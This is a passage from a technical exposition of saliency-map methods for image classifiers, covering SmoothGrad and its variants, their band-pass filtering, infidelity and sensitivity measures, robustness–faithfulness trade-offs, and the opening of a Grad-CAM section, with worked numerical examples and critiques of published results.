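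*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both. NoiseGrad computes the gradient of an average over many slightly different networks, rather than of one network's output averaged over nearby images.

### A ripple under Gaussian noise

A function of one pixel is enough to calculate what the blur removes. Let

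f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), with slope f′(x) = 1 + 2cos(20x).

The function rises steadily overall, but its slope swings between −1 and 3. For a noisy copy, the cosine term becomes

cos(20x + 20ε) = cos(20x) cos(20ε) − sin(20x) sin(20ε).

The last term averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The average of cos(kε) for Gaussian noise is e^(−k²σ²/2), which equals e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 for k = 20 and σ = 0.1. The smoothed slope is therefore about 1 + 0.27cos(20x). It is the exact slope of the blurred function x + 0.0135 sin(20x), whose ripple is about one-seventh the size of the original's.

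The raw and smoothed slopes differ by 1.73cos(20x). A squared cosine averages to one half over full cycles, so the mean squared difference is 1.73²/2, or about 1.5. This is large, about half the raw slope's mean square of 3. The explanation gap measures this kind of mean squared difference, although for a real network it would be summed over all pixels and images.

| Noise σ | Smoothed slope | Slope at x = 0 | Mean squared gap |
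|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 2cos(20x) | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 + 1.21cos(20x) | 2.21 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1 + 0.27cos(20x) | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 1 + 0.0007cos(20x) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Whether the loss matters depends on the size of the perturbation. If x rises from 0 to 0.01, f rises by 0.030. The raw slope predicts this almost exactly, while the smoothed slope for σ = 0.1 predicts only 0.013. If x rises from 0 to 0.3, f rises by 0.27, but the raw slope predicts 0.90 and the smoothed slope predicts 0.38. Smoothing therefore makes the prediction worse for the small step and better for the large one, even though the gap is 1.5 in both cases.

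Using a finite number of copies also introduces sampling error. At x = 0 and σ = 0.1, the slopes of the noisy copies have a standard deviation of 1.39. The average of 50 copies has a standard error of 1.39/√50, so SmoothGrad would return roughly 1.27 ± 0.20. Quadrupling the number of copies would halve this error, but the average would still converge to about 1.27, not to the raw slope of 3.

### Absolute values and squares

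When a method drops the signs of derivatives, it matters whether it does so before or after averaging. Smilkov and colleagues take absolute values after averaging, so their map still gives the size of each derivative of the blurred network, but not its sign. SmoothGrad-Squared instead averages the squared derivatives, and another variant averages their absolute values. The proof does not carry over to these variants because squaring and taking absolute values are not linear. The average of the squares, for instance, generally differs from the square of the average.

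The difference between them is the variance:

E[(∇S)²] = (E[∇S])² + Var(∇S),

where each operation applies to one pixel at a time. For the ripple at x = 0, the average square is 3.54. The blurred function's slope contributes 1.27² = 1.61, and the variance contributes 1.93. So more than half of the squared map's value comes from fluctuations that the signed average cancels.

With more than one pixel, there may be no surrogate. Let S = x₁x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁). Squaring each component and averaging over the noise gives (x₂² + σ², x₁² + σ²). If these were the partial derivatives of some smooth function, differentiating the first with respect to x₂ would give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to x₁. The results are 2x₂ and 2x₁, which differ unless x₁ = x₂. Taking square roots of the averages doesn't fix this.

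Averaging squared gradients has an advantage when a pixel's derivative changes sign across the noisy copies. If the derivative is +10 for half of the copies and −10 for the other half, the signed average is 0, as if the pixel had no effect on the output, while the average square is 100. Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their 2024 work on spectral properties, point out more generally that noise symmetric around the image extracts only the odd part of the function, the part that changes sign when the perturbation is reversed. They see this as a reason to prefer squares, because an attribution should reflect a pixel's total contribution.

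### Noise and differentiation form a band-pass filter

Differentiation, the high-pass filter of the previous section, multiplies a wave with frequency k = 2πω by k, and the ripple calculation shows that noise multiplies it by e^(−k²σ²/2). This second factor is close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones, so noise acts as a low-pass filter. Together, the two factors give

k e^(−k²σ²/2).

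The product is small for very slow waves, because they have little slope, and for very fast ones, because averaging over the noise cancels them out. This makes it a band-pass filter. For σ = 0.1, it has the following effect.

| Frequency k | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 0.0002 |

Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives a peak at k = 1/σ, or ω = 1/(2πσ). With σ = 0.1, the peak is at about 1.6 cycles as the pixel goes from black to white. Doubling σ halves the peak frequency. These are function frequencies, so the filter is not equivalent to blurring the finished map. But Mehrpanah and colleagues observed that features with high spatial frequency were more likely to have high function frequency.

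For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah and colleagues derived the filter ω² e^(−8π²σ²ω²), which peaks at ω = 1/(2√2πσ), or about 1.1 cycles for σ = 0.1. They used the filter to explain why maps become smoother as the noise increases, and why maps made at different noise levels can disagree.

The filter formula for squares is wrong, as the ripple shows. Noise spreads the ripple's power evenly over x but does not remove it. With σ = 0.1, the average square is 3 + 0.54cos(20x). Its mean over x is 3 at every noise level, with 1 coming from the steady trend and 2 from the ripple. The formula instead predicts that noise with σ = 0.1 reduces the ripple's contribution to the squared map by a factor of e^(−8), to 0.03 per cent of its original size.

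The derivation mistakenly replaces the average squared gradient with the total power of a gradient that has already been blurred. Blurring lets the ripple's rises and falls cancel, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient before averaging, which prevents cancellation. The band-pass analysis is therefore sound for the signed average, but it does not explain the squared version used in most of the paper's experiments.

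### How the noise setting changes the map

Mehrpanah and colleagues also proved that changing σ can reverse which of two pixels looks more important. In their example, two pixels contribute equally to the prediction in total, one through a low-frequency wave and the other through a high-frequency wave. Under their filter, the high-frequency pixel has the higher value when σ is small, and the low-frequency pixel has the higher value when σ is large. They call this a contradiction within the explanation method.

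Their proof relies on the faulty formula, but the conclusion is still true. Take the score S = x₁ + 0.06 sin(20x₂) at x₂ = 0:

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | 1.20 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Raw gradient, squared | 1 | 1.44 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.72 |

The ranking reverses in both versions at a σ of about 0.03. In the signed version, this happens because the noise filters out the ripple. In the squared version, the average also includes nearby points where the ripple is flatter, which lowers it.

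Smoothing can also change the gradient's sign. In the earlier example with f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), the raw slope at x = 0.157 is −1, while the smoothed slope for σ = 0.1 is 0.73. A small increase in the pixel's brightness lowers the output, but a larger increase raises it. Mehrpanah and colleagues found pixels whose sign changed with the noise level in SmoothGrad maps of ResNet-50.

Such maps need not contradict each other, since they can be read as describing different perturbation scales, but only if each map is reported with its σ. Sarpong and Commey's survey treats the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that define an attribution method, because it determines which neighbourhood counts as local. The survey recommends that studies report these choices along with the map.

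The number of copies also affects the result. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, held σ at 0.15 and compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800 copies, using 1,735 ImageNet images and two standard classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The pixel values changed even though the maps looked stable. Between 50 and 800 copies, the values for ResNet-50 changed more than five times as much as those for a "robust" ResNet-50, a version trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. The maps were also highly sensitive to σ.

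Averaging over more copies gives a better estimate of the same blurred network's gradient, so the differences between the results for 50 and 800 copies are sampling error. Changing σ changes which blurred network's gradient is being estimated.

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the standard ResNet-50 with raw gradients of the robust version. As the number of noisy copies rose from 0 to 800, their similarity, on a common measure of image structure, increased to about 1.4 times its starting value. The researchers warned that denoising may mislead users, since it makes one classifier's explanation look more like another's. The two classifiers differ considerably, with the standard one 75.6 per cent accurate on ImageNet's validation images and the robust one 56.3 per cent. The result fits the proof above, since SmoothGrad describes a smoother function than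 the network's own. But similar maps do not prove that the blurred network behaves like the robust one, and the researchers did not compare the predictions of those two networks.

### Choosing one noise level, or averaging over many

Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed two methods that don't require the user to choose σ. The first uses a matched noise scale, which is the σ that minimizes the angle between the classifier's power spectrum and the band-pass filter when both are treated as vectors. For Gaussian noise, the cosine of this angle is proportional to σ^(5/2) times the SmoothGrad-Squared value, so they compute squared maps at many noise levels, multiply each by σ^(5/2), and choose the level with the largest result. They can choose one level for a whole dataset or a separate level for each image.

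This procedure has the same problem as the formula for squares. For the ripple, the average square stays near 3 however strong the noise is, so multiplying it by σ^(5/2) gives a number that grows with σ without limit. Mehrpanah and colleagues did find maxima for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on Food101, a dataset of food photographs. They also limited the noise to a range chosen by watching the network's predictions for abnormal behaviour. The matched scale can therefore serve as a reproducible rule for choosing σ, but the theory does not establish that it extracts the most information about the classifier.

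Their other remedy is SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps with equal weight over noise levels from zero to the maximum. They fade the image as the noise grows to keep the overall brightness range similar. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's squared value is highest. In one of their animal photographs, the nose reached its highest value at stronger noise than the rest of the head, which they interpreted as a sign that the nose is a more stable feature for the network. SpectralLens does not depend on a single σ, but it still depends on the range of noise levels and the equal weights.

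They evaluated the maps with insertion and deletion scores on 10,000 ImageNet images. The table shows results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and includes Petsiuk and colleagues' masking method, RISE, for comparison.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, usual noise | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, matched noise | 0.412 | 0.170 |
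| RISE | 0.412 | 0.298 |

SpectralLens had the lowest deletion score of all, 0.149, but that was on ViT-B/16, which uses the smooth activation GELU and so is not a ReLU network. The remedies did less well on ResNet-50, which is a ReLU network. SmoothGrad's deletion score there was 0.179, and the squared version with the usual noise improved it to 0.157. Matched noise (0.187) and SpectralLens (0.169) both scored worse than the squared version with the usual noise.

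The low insertion score of signed SmoothGrad may also be partly due to how the pixels were ranked. Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked pixels by the negative of the signed gradient, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives came first. They justified this with a minus sign in their formula for the signed average, but that minus sign cancels with another in the Fourier transform, so the formula correctly gives a positive slope for a rising sine wave. A fairer comparison would rank pixels by the absolute value of the signed average, which is what Smilkov and colleagues displayed. Without that comparison, we can't separate the benefit of squaring from the benefit of ignoring the sign.

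Mehrpanah and colleagues used the scores to check their design choices, not to rank methods. They also pointed out that tests have their own frequency bias. For example, removing patches instead of single pixels acts as another low-pass filter, this one across the image's width and height.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues had already found a large difference between the signed and squared versions in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They used a test called remove and retrain (ROAR), which Shah and colleagues later adapted as DiffROAR. Both tests train new networks on the altered images so that the networks are familiar with missing pixels.

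Hooker and colleagues used a saliency method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaced a fraction of the highest-ranked pixels, from 10 to 90 per cent, with the average colour. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If a method ranks pixels well, this network should be much less accurate, because the most informative pixels are gone. They used a random ranking as the baseline.

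On ImageNet, Food101 and a collection of bird photographs, SmoothGrad did no better than the random ranking, despite the extra computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better. VarGrad maps the variance of the gradients across noisy copies, so it contains only the fluctuations that a signed average cancels. Its success suggests that not all of the speckle is meaningless, because the fluctuations carry information about where the useful pixels are, even if their signs and exact values are unstable.

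Later work cast doubt on ROAR as a test of faithfulness. Like DiffROAR, ROAR may give a map a high score for marking information that only the retrained network uses.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed that ROAR has a different problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. Suppose a map marks exactly the pixels of a goldfish. Replacing them with a flat colour leaves a goldfish-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. The network's accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores a good map poorly. Rong and colleagues also found that ROAR's ranking of methods depended on whether they removed the most important or the least important pixels first. They instead filled each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the holes harder to detect. The rankings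 from the two orders then agreed much better, and retraining was no longer necessary.

Because of these problems, SmoothGrad's failure to beat random rankings does not prove that its maps are unfaithful. The gradient of the blurred network may correctly predict how the average score responds to a change in the image, even if the pixels where it is largest are not the ones a new network would need to learn the label.

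## Infidelity and robustness: does smoothing always cost faithfulness?

SmoothGrad moves a saliency map away from the raw gradient and usually makes it more robust. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations* that smoothing can also make the map more faithful, while Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that it can make the map less faithful. These results can both be true because faithfulness depends on what we compare the map with and on the size of the changes we want it to predict.

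### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues treat a saliency map as a set of predictions. Suppose a perturbation I changes the image from x to x − I. A map Φ predicts that the class score S will fall by I·Φ, which is each pixel's change multiplied by its map value and summed over all pixels. The infidelity is the mean squared error of this prediction:

INFD(Φ, x) = E[(I·Φ(x) − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²].

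The average E is over perturbations from a distribution that the user chooses, so a map's infidelity is undefined without that choice. If the perturbations change one pixel at a time by an amount that shrinks to zero, the raw gradient has the lowest infidelity. If each perturbation instead sets one pixel to zero, the map with the lowest infidelity, multiplied by the image, gives the drop in score from removing each pixel in this way.

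Their measure of robustness is maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a distance r of the image:

SENS(Φ, x, r) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Unlike Lipschitz stability, max-sensitivity does not divide by the change in the input, so it stays finite at the border of a linear region. At the input (0.60, 0.59) of the two-pixel network from the first section, max-sensitivity is 2.83 for r = 0.02, which is the size of the gradient's jump from (1, 5) to (3, 3).

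A map that is the same for every image, such as a blank one or one that always highlights the centre, has a maximum sensitivity of zero at any radius. It is perfectly robust but contains no information about the network, so Yeh and colleagues want to lower sensitivity only where infidelity does not rise.

### When smoothing lowers both

Smoothing replaces the map at x with a weighted average of the maps at nearby images z, where a kernel k supplies the weights. SmoothGrad uses a Gaussian kernel. Yeh and colleagues prove that

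SENS(Φₖ, x, r) ≤ E_z[SENS(Φ, z, r)],

where Φₖ is the smoothed map and E_z is the average over the kernel. The proof takes two steps. When the image moves, the change in the smoothed map is the average of the changes in the nearby maps, and an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths. Each of those lengths is in turn at most the maximum sensitivity at its own z.

The right-hand side is an average over the neighbourhood, not the sensitivity at x, so smoothing can make the map less robust at a particular image. Take a single unit max(0, x) at x = −0.2. Its slope is zero for every input within 0.1 of that point, so the raw gradient has a sensitivity of zero there. With σ = 0.2, the smoothed slope rises from 0.16 at −0.2 to 0.31 at −0.1. Smoothing spreads the jump in slope at the kink over a wider area, which reduces sensitivity for inputs close to the kink but increases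 it for those further away.

The corresponding theorem for infidelity needs two constants. Write Δ(x) = S(x) − S(x − I) for the true change in score, and let E average over both the perturbations and the nearby images z. Then

C₁ = max E[(Δ(z) − Δ(x))²] / E[(I·Φ(z) − Δ(x))²],

C₂ = max E_I[(E_z[I·Φ(z) − Δ(x)])²] / E[(I·Φ(z) − Δ(x))²],

where each maximum runs over all images x. The theorem is

INFD(Φₖ, x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · E_z[INFD(Φ, z)].

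C₁ is small if the network responds to a perturbation in nearly the same way at neighbouring images, but the maps at those images predict the response badly. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small if some neighbouring maps predict too much and others too little, so that their errors cancel in the average. If C₂ is below 1 − 2√C₁, the smoothed map is guaranteed to have lower infidelity than the neighbourhood's average. The paper states the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but 1 − 2√C₁ is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4.

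The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) from the previous section shows when these conditions hold. Let the smoothing noise be σ = 0.1 and the perturbations be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then C₁ is about 0.04 and C₂ about 0.05, so the smoothed slope has at most 8 per cent of the average infidelity of the raw slopes around it. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, C₁ is about 0.55 and the theorem gives no guarantee. As the perturbations shrink further, C₁ approaches 1, because the raw gradient at each z then predicts the response at z almost perfectly. The theorem therefore covers raw gradients only when the perturbations are large compared with the distance over which the gradient fluctuates.

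Yeh and colleagues also show that an explanation much more sensitive than the network must be unfaithful somewhere. In the two-pixel network, suppose the second pixel falls by 0.4. The gradient at (0.60, 0.59) predicts a drop of 2.0 in the score, and the gradient at (0.60, 0.61) predicts 1.2. The true drops are 1.37 and 1.41. Since the predictions differ by 0.8 and the true values by only 0.04, at least one prediction must be wrong by at least 0.38.

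They also give an example where averaging fixes the problem. A function of two inputs, a and b, has a gradient that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), so b seems to have no effect. But raising b by 4 raises the function from 16 to 18. A gradient averaged over a very wide area is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

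### Tests with large perturbations

Yeh and colleagues averaged gradients over 200 noisy copies of each image, with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel. For MNIST, the perturbation replaced the whole image with a black one plus Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it removed square patches, and the maps were the gradients multiplied by the image. The table also gives results for the map that minimizes infidelity for the given perturbations.

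| Map | MNIST: sensitivity | MNIST: infidelity | CIFAR-10: sensitivity | CIFAR-10: infidelity | ImageNet: sensitivity | ImageNet: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

On MNIST, smoothing more than halved the infidelity. On ImageNet, it halved the sensitivity but had almost no effect on infidelity. The most faithful ImageNet map was also more sensitive than the raw gradient, so faithfulness to large changes doesn't require robustness. (The paper's summary is that SmoothGrad improved both measures throughout, but on CIFAR-10 the sensitivity did not change.)

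These infidelities measure only the relative values of the pixels, because the researchers first multiplied each map by the constant that minimized its infidelity. For a function of one pixel, slopes of 3 and 1.27 would therefore get the same score.

The effect on infidelity also depended on the amount of smoothing. As Yeh and colleagues widened the noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. The survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise concludes that robustness and faithfulness can conflict but need not.

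Yeh and colleagues then tested whether people learn more from maps with lower infidelity. They trained one classifier that relied on a picture of a bird or frog and another that relied on a caption beside it. Sixteen people saw the maps and guessed which half the classifier was using. They were right 47 per cent of the time with raw gradients, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad and 88 per cent with the lowest-infidelity map. Each figure comes from 32 answers, so SmoothGrad beat the raw gradient by one answer, and both results are what guessing would produce. The lowest-infidelity map did help, but its perturbations removed exactly one half of the image at a time, and people had to choose between those same two halves.

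### When robustness costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian prove that a network's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust network automatically gets robust explanations. However, *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that adversarial training loses this advantage on larger datasets. Tan and Tian also prove that composing a non-robust network with a kernel, as SmoothGrad does when it blurs the network, makes the explanations strictly more robust. They show that SmoothGrad can lose faithfulness as it gains robustness, and report that experiments with six explanation methods and four networks agree with the theory.

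They present the argument as valid for any model, but it can show only that smoothing may reduce faithfulness. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging leaves the gradient unchanged.

*On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) finds a similar trade-off when faithfulness is measured as closeness to the raw gradient. The paper defines fidelity error as the largest expected distance between the smoothed and raw maps, and bounds it by Λσ√m, where m is the number of pixel values and Λ depends on the network's weights.

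If the gradient changes by at most Λ times the change in the input, a short argument gives a bound of this form. Noisy copies are at most σ√m from the image on average, so their gradients differ from the raw gradient by at most Λσ√m on average. The mean of those gradients therefore also differs from the raw gradient by at most Λσ√m. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and σ = 0.1, the bound is about 39Λ.

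A ReLU network violates the assumption at every border. Just below the kink of max(0, x), the raw slope is 0, but the smoothed slope is close to 0.5 whenever σ is much larger than the distance to the kink. Even at σ = 0.001, the two slopes differ by almost 0.5 for inputs close enough to the kink, so no bound proportional to σ can hold for all inputs.

A growing upper bound also does not prove that the error itself keeps growing. For f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x), the mean squared gap between the raw and smoothed slopes levels off at 2 once the noise is wide enough to average out the ripple.

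The benefit in Ye and Farnia's trade-off is stability, which also differs from robustness to changes in the image. A map is stable if it changes little when the network is trained on different data. Ye and Farnia trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps of the same test image. The two SmoothGrad maps were more alike than the two raw gradients, but they differed from the raw gradients. Ye and Farnia recommend fidelity for debugging one network's mistake, and stability for using a network to discover patterns in the data, since such patterns should not depend on which images were in the training set.

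Smoothing can also move an explanation further from the raw gradient without making it more robust. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) found this for a cubic function. For example, f(x) = x³ has slope 3x², and averaging that slope over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². The added 3σ² is the same at every input, so the slopes at two neighbouring inputs differ by as much as before, but both are further from their raw values. The paper proposes choosing how much weight to give each property and then optimizing the explanation directly, instead of varying SmoothGrad's noise to look for a good compromise.

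### A trade-off for maps used as masks

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy without comparing the map to the raw gradient. In the paper, a saliency map m is a mask with values between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by m, pixel by pixel, darkens the pixels that m marks as unimportant. A map is accurate if the classifier still recognises the masked image, and robust if the same mask also works for nearby images.

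The loss is L(x, m) = −log P, where P is the probability of the original class for the masked image. Lim and colleagues approximate this loss by a quadratic function near x and derive a distance α within which the classification stays correct:

α ≥ 2c / (‖m‖₁ · G), with c = τ − L(x, m).

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the map's values, G depends on the slope and curvature of the loss, and τ is the highest loss at which the classification is still correct. A map with fewer bright pixels has a smaller ‖m‖₁ and so a larger guaranteed distance. But if the map hides pixels that the classifier needs, the loss rises and c falls.

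For example, τ is 0.69 for two labels. Suppose a smaller mask halves ‖m‖₁ but lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Then c falls from 0.59 to 0.18. If G stays the same, the guaranteed distance shrinks by 38 per cent despite the smaller mask.

Lim and colleagues place the trade-off elsewhere, arguing that accuracy increases with ‖m‖₁. They cite an upper bound on the loss, but that bound grows with ‖m‖₁, so it gives larger maps a weaker guarantee of accuracy. The drop in c supports their conclusion better.

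RelEx learns a mask m that keeps the loss low over a batch of noisy copies of the image, with a penalty on ‖m‖₁. Masking adversarial images with RelEx recovered the original class much more reliably than masking them with earlier methods, including SmoothGrad. This test favours RelEx because its masks are trained to preserve the class, whereas SmoothGrad averages gradients and was not designed to produce masks.

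### The size of the perturbation

For f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x) at x = 0, the raw slope of 3 predicts the effect of a step of 0.01 better than SmoothGrad's slope of 1.27 (for σ = 0.1), as the previous section showed. For a step of 0.5, the smoothed slope is more accurate. It predicts a rise of 0.64 and the raw slope predicts 1.5, while f actually rises by 0.45.

If faithfulness means closeness to the raw gradient, the smoothed slope is equally unfaithful in both cases, since it differs from the raw slope by 1.73 whatever the step. With infidelity as the measure, the result depends on the step. The table shows the square root of infidelity, which is the typical error of the prediction, for Gaussian perturbations of x with four different standard deviations.

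| Slope at x = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 3.00 | 0.0005 | 0.047 | 0.185 | 1.003 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.05: 2.21 | 0.0075 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.611 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1: 1.27 | 0.0169 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.153 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5: 1.00 | 0.0196 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

For perturbations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, SmoothGrad with the same σ gives the best slope in the table. More generally, SmoothGrad has the lowest infidelity of all possible maps for Gaussian perturbations that match its noise.

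To prove this, set the derivative of the infidelity with respect to Φ to zero. For Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation σ in every pixel, this gives

σ²Φ = E[I(S(x) − S(x − I))].

The term with S(x) vanishes because I has mean zero. Writing ε = −I turns the rest into E[ε S(x + ε)]. Integrating by parts against the Gaussian density gives σ²E[∇S(x + ε)], so

Φ = E[∇S(x + ε)],

which is SmoothGrad's map in the limit of many copies. ∎

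The proof holds for ReLU networks because the borders between their linear regions have no volume. It also explains why SmoothGrad was not the best map in the experiments of Yeh and colleagues, which perturbed images by blacking them out or removing squares.

With σ = 0.1 and matching perturbations, even the best map leaves about a fifth of the mean squared change in f unexplained, because no straight line can follow the ripple. A blank map, which always predicts no change, has a typical error of 0.143 for these perturbations, compared with 0.185 for the raw slope. So at this input, where the raw slope is at its steepest, the blank map has lower infidelity than the raw gradient, although it is perfectly insensitive and uninformative.

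### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, made this dependence on the neighbourhood part of the definition of an explanation. In their framework, an explanation is a simple function g that approximates the network f around an image x₀:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where g comes from a class of interpretable functions, the random perturbation ξ defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures the disagreement between f and g. If g is linear, its weights are the saliency map.

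SmoothGrad fits this framework with Gaussian noise and a loss equal to the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. A linear g has one constant gradient, and the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from a set of gradients is their average. As σ shrinks to zero, this average becomes the raw gradient. Both methods therefore fit a linear g to f with the same loss, and differ only in neighbourhood size. Han and colleagues show that eight methods fit the framework, but Grad-CAM does not.

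They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in the interpretable class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d. This follows from the definition of d, because the explanation belongs to the class and so must have a loss of at least d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

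For the ripple, d is 0.01 if the loss is the squared error. The line g(x) = x achieves it, with errors of up to 0.1 at the ripple's peaks, and every other line has a larger error somewhere. The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the bad neighbourhood it guarantees may not be one that anyone cares about, and the loss it guarantees there is no larger than the best line's worst loss. If the network is linear, d is zero and one explanation works everywhere.

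Han and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They changed the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved, which should be little if the ranking is good. SmoothGrad and raw gradients did best when the features were changed by adding Gaussian noise. When the features were set to zero, other methods did better, such as Occlusion, which records how the output changes when a feature is removed. The data were tabular rather than images, but the deletion score also sets inputs to a constant, so it may similarly favour methods based on removing features.

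The raw gradient describes a function only in the smallest possible neighbourhood, and on its own it implies nothing about larger ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for polynomials. Knowing only a polynomial's value and gradient at one point doesn't constrain its values at any finite set of other points, because some polynomial fits them all. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that it is bounded and changes smoothly. In a related result, Yeh and colleagues show that the raw gradient's infidelity is at most E[‖I‖⁴] · L²/2, where I is the perturbation and L limits how fast the gradient changes, so doubling the size of the perturbations multiplies the bound by 16. ReLU networks have no finite L at their borders, so neither guarantee covers them.

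### Robust maps and smooth maps

The sensitivity theorems concern robustness, not smoothness across pixels, and in general neither property implies the other. A linear classifier with weights 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has the same map for every image, so its map is perfectly robust but grainy. The sawtooth network from the first section has a map that is flat across pixels for every image, but the whole map jumps from positive to negative when the image brightens slightly.

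Robustness does imply smoothness under one extra condition. Suppose that shifting the image sideways by one pixel, with the edge wrapping around, never changes the class score. Write T for the shift. The raw gradient M then shifts along with the image, so M(Tx) = TM(x), and

‖M(x) − TM(x)‖ = ‖M(x) − M(Tx)‖ ≤ SENS(M, x, ‖x − Tx‖).

The left-hand side adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the map. If the map is robust over a radius as large as the shift, these differences have to be small. This result does not apply to the linear classifier above because its score changes when the image shifts. In convolutional networks, the score usually stays only approximately the same under a shift.

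The radius can also be large. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, shifting a 224 by 224 colour image by one pixel moves it a distance of about 19. Robustness to changes too small to see is therefore not enough to make a map smooth.

Conversely, blurring a finished map across its pixels can make it more robust. In the two-pixel network, replacing both values with their mean turns (1, 5) into (3, 3) and leaves (3, 3) unchanged. The jump at the border, (2, −2), disappears because it averages to zero over the two pixels. The jumps from edge filters largely cancel in the same way, but the sawtooth network's do not, because all its pixels change together.

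Mehrpanah and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and smoothness across pixels, so evidence that SmoothGrad lowers both sensitivity and infidelity doesn't refute it. A smoothed map can also widen their explanation gap while predicting large changes better.

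## Grad-CAM: a coarse map from the last convolutional layer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that averages gradients over positions within a single image, whereas SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM works on the output of a late layer instead of on the pixels. The result is a soft patch of colour over part of the photograph, usually the object that the label names.

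### From feature maps to a heatmap

A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Later layers have smaller grids, and their filters respond to larger and more complex patterns. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for Grad-CAM because they expected it to best balance recognisable content with information about position.

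Write A^k for feature map k, A^k_ij for its activation in row i and column j, and Z for the number of cells. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score S_c with respect to every activation and averages these derivatives over each feature map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij.

The average α_k serves as the weight of the whole feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

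M = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

Finally, it enlarges M to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring grid values.

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with two cells each.

| | Left cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activations | 4 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradients | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Map 2, activations | 1 | 3 |
| Map 2, gradients | −0.1 | −0.3 |

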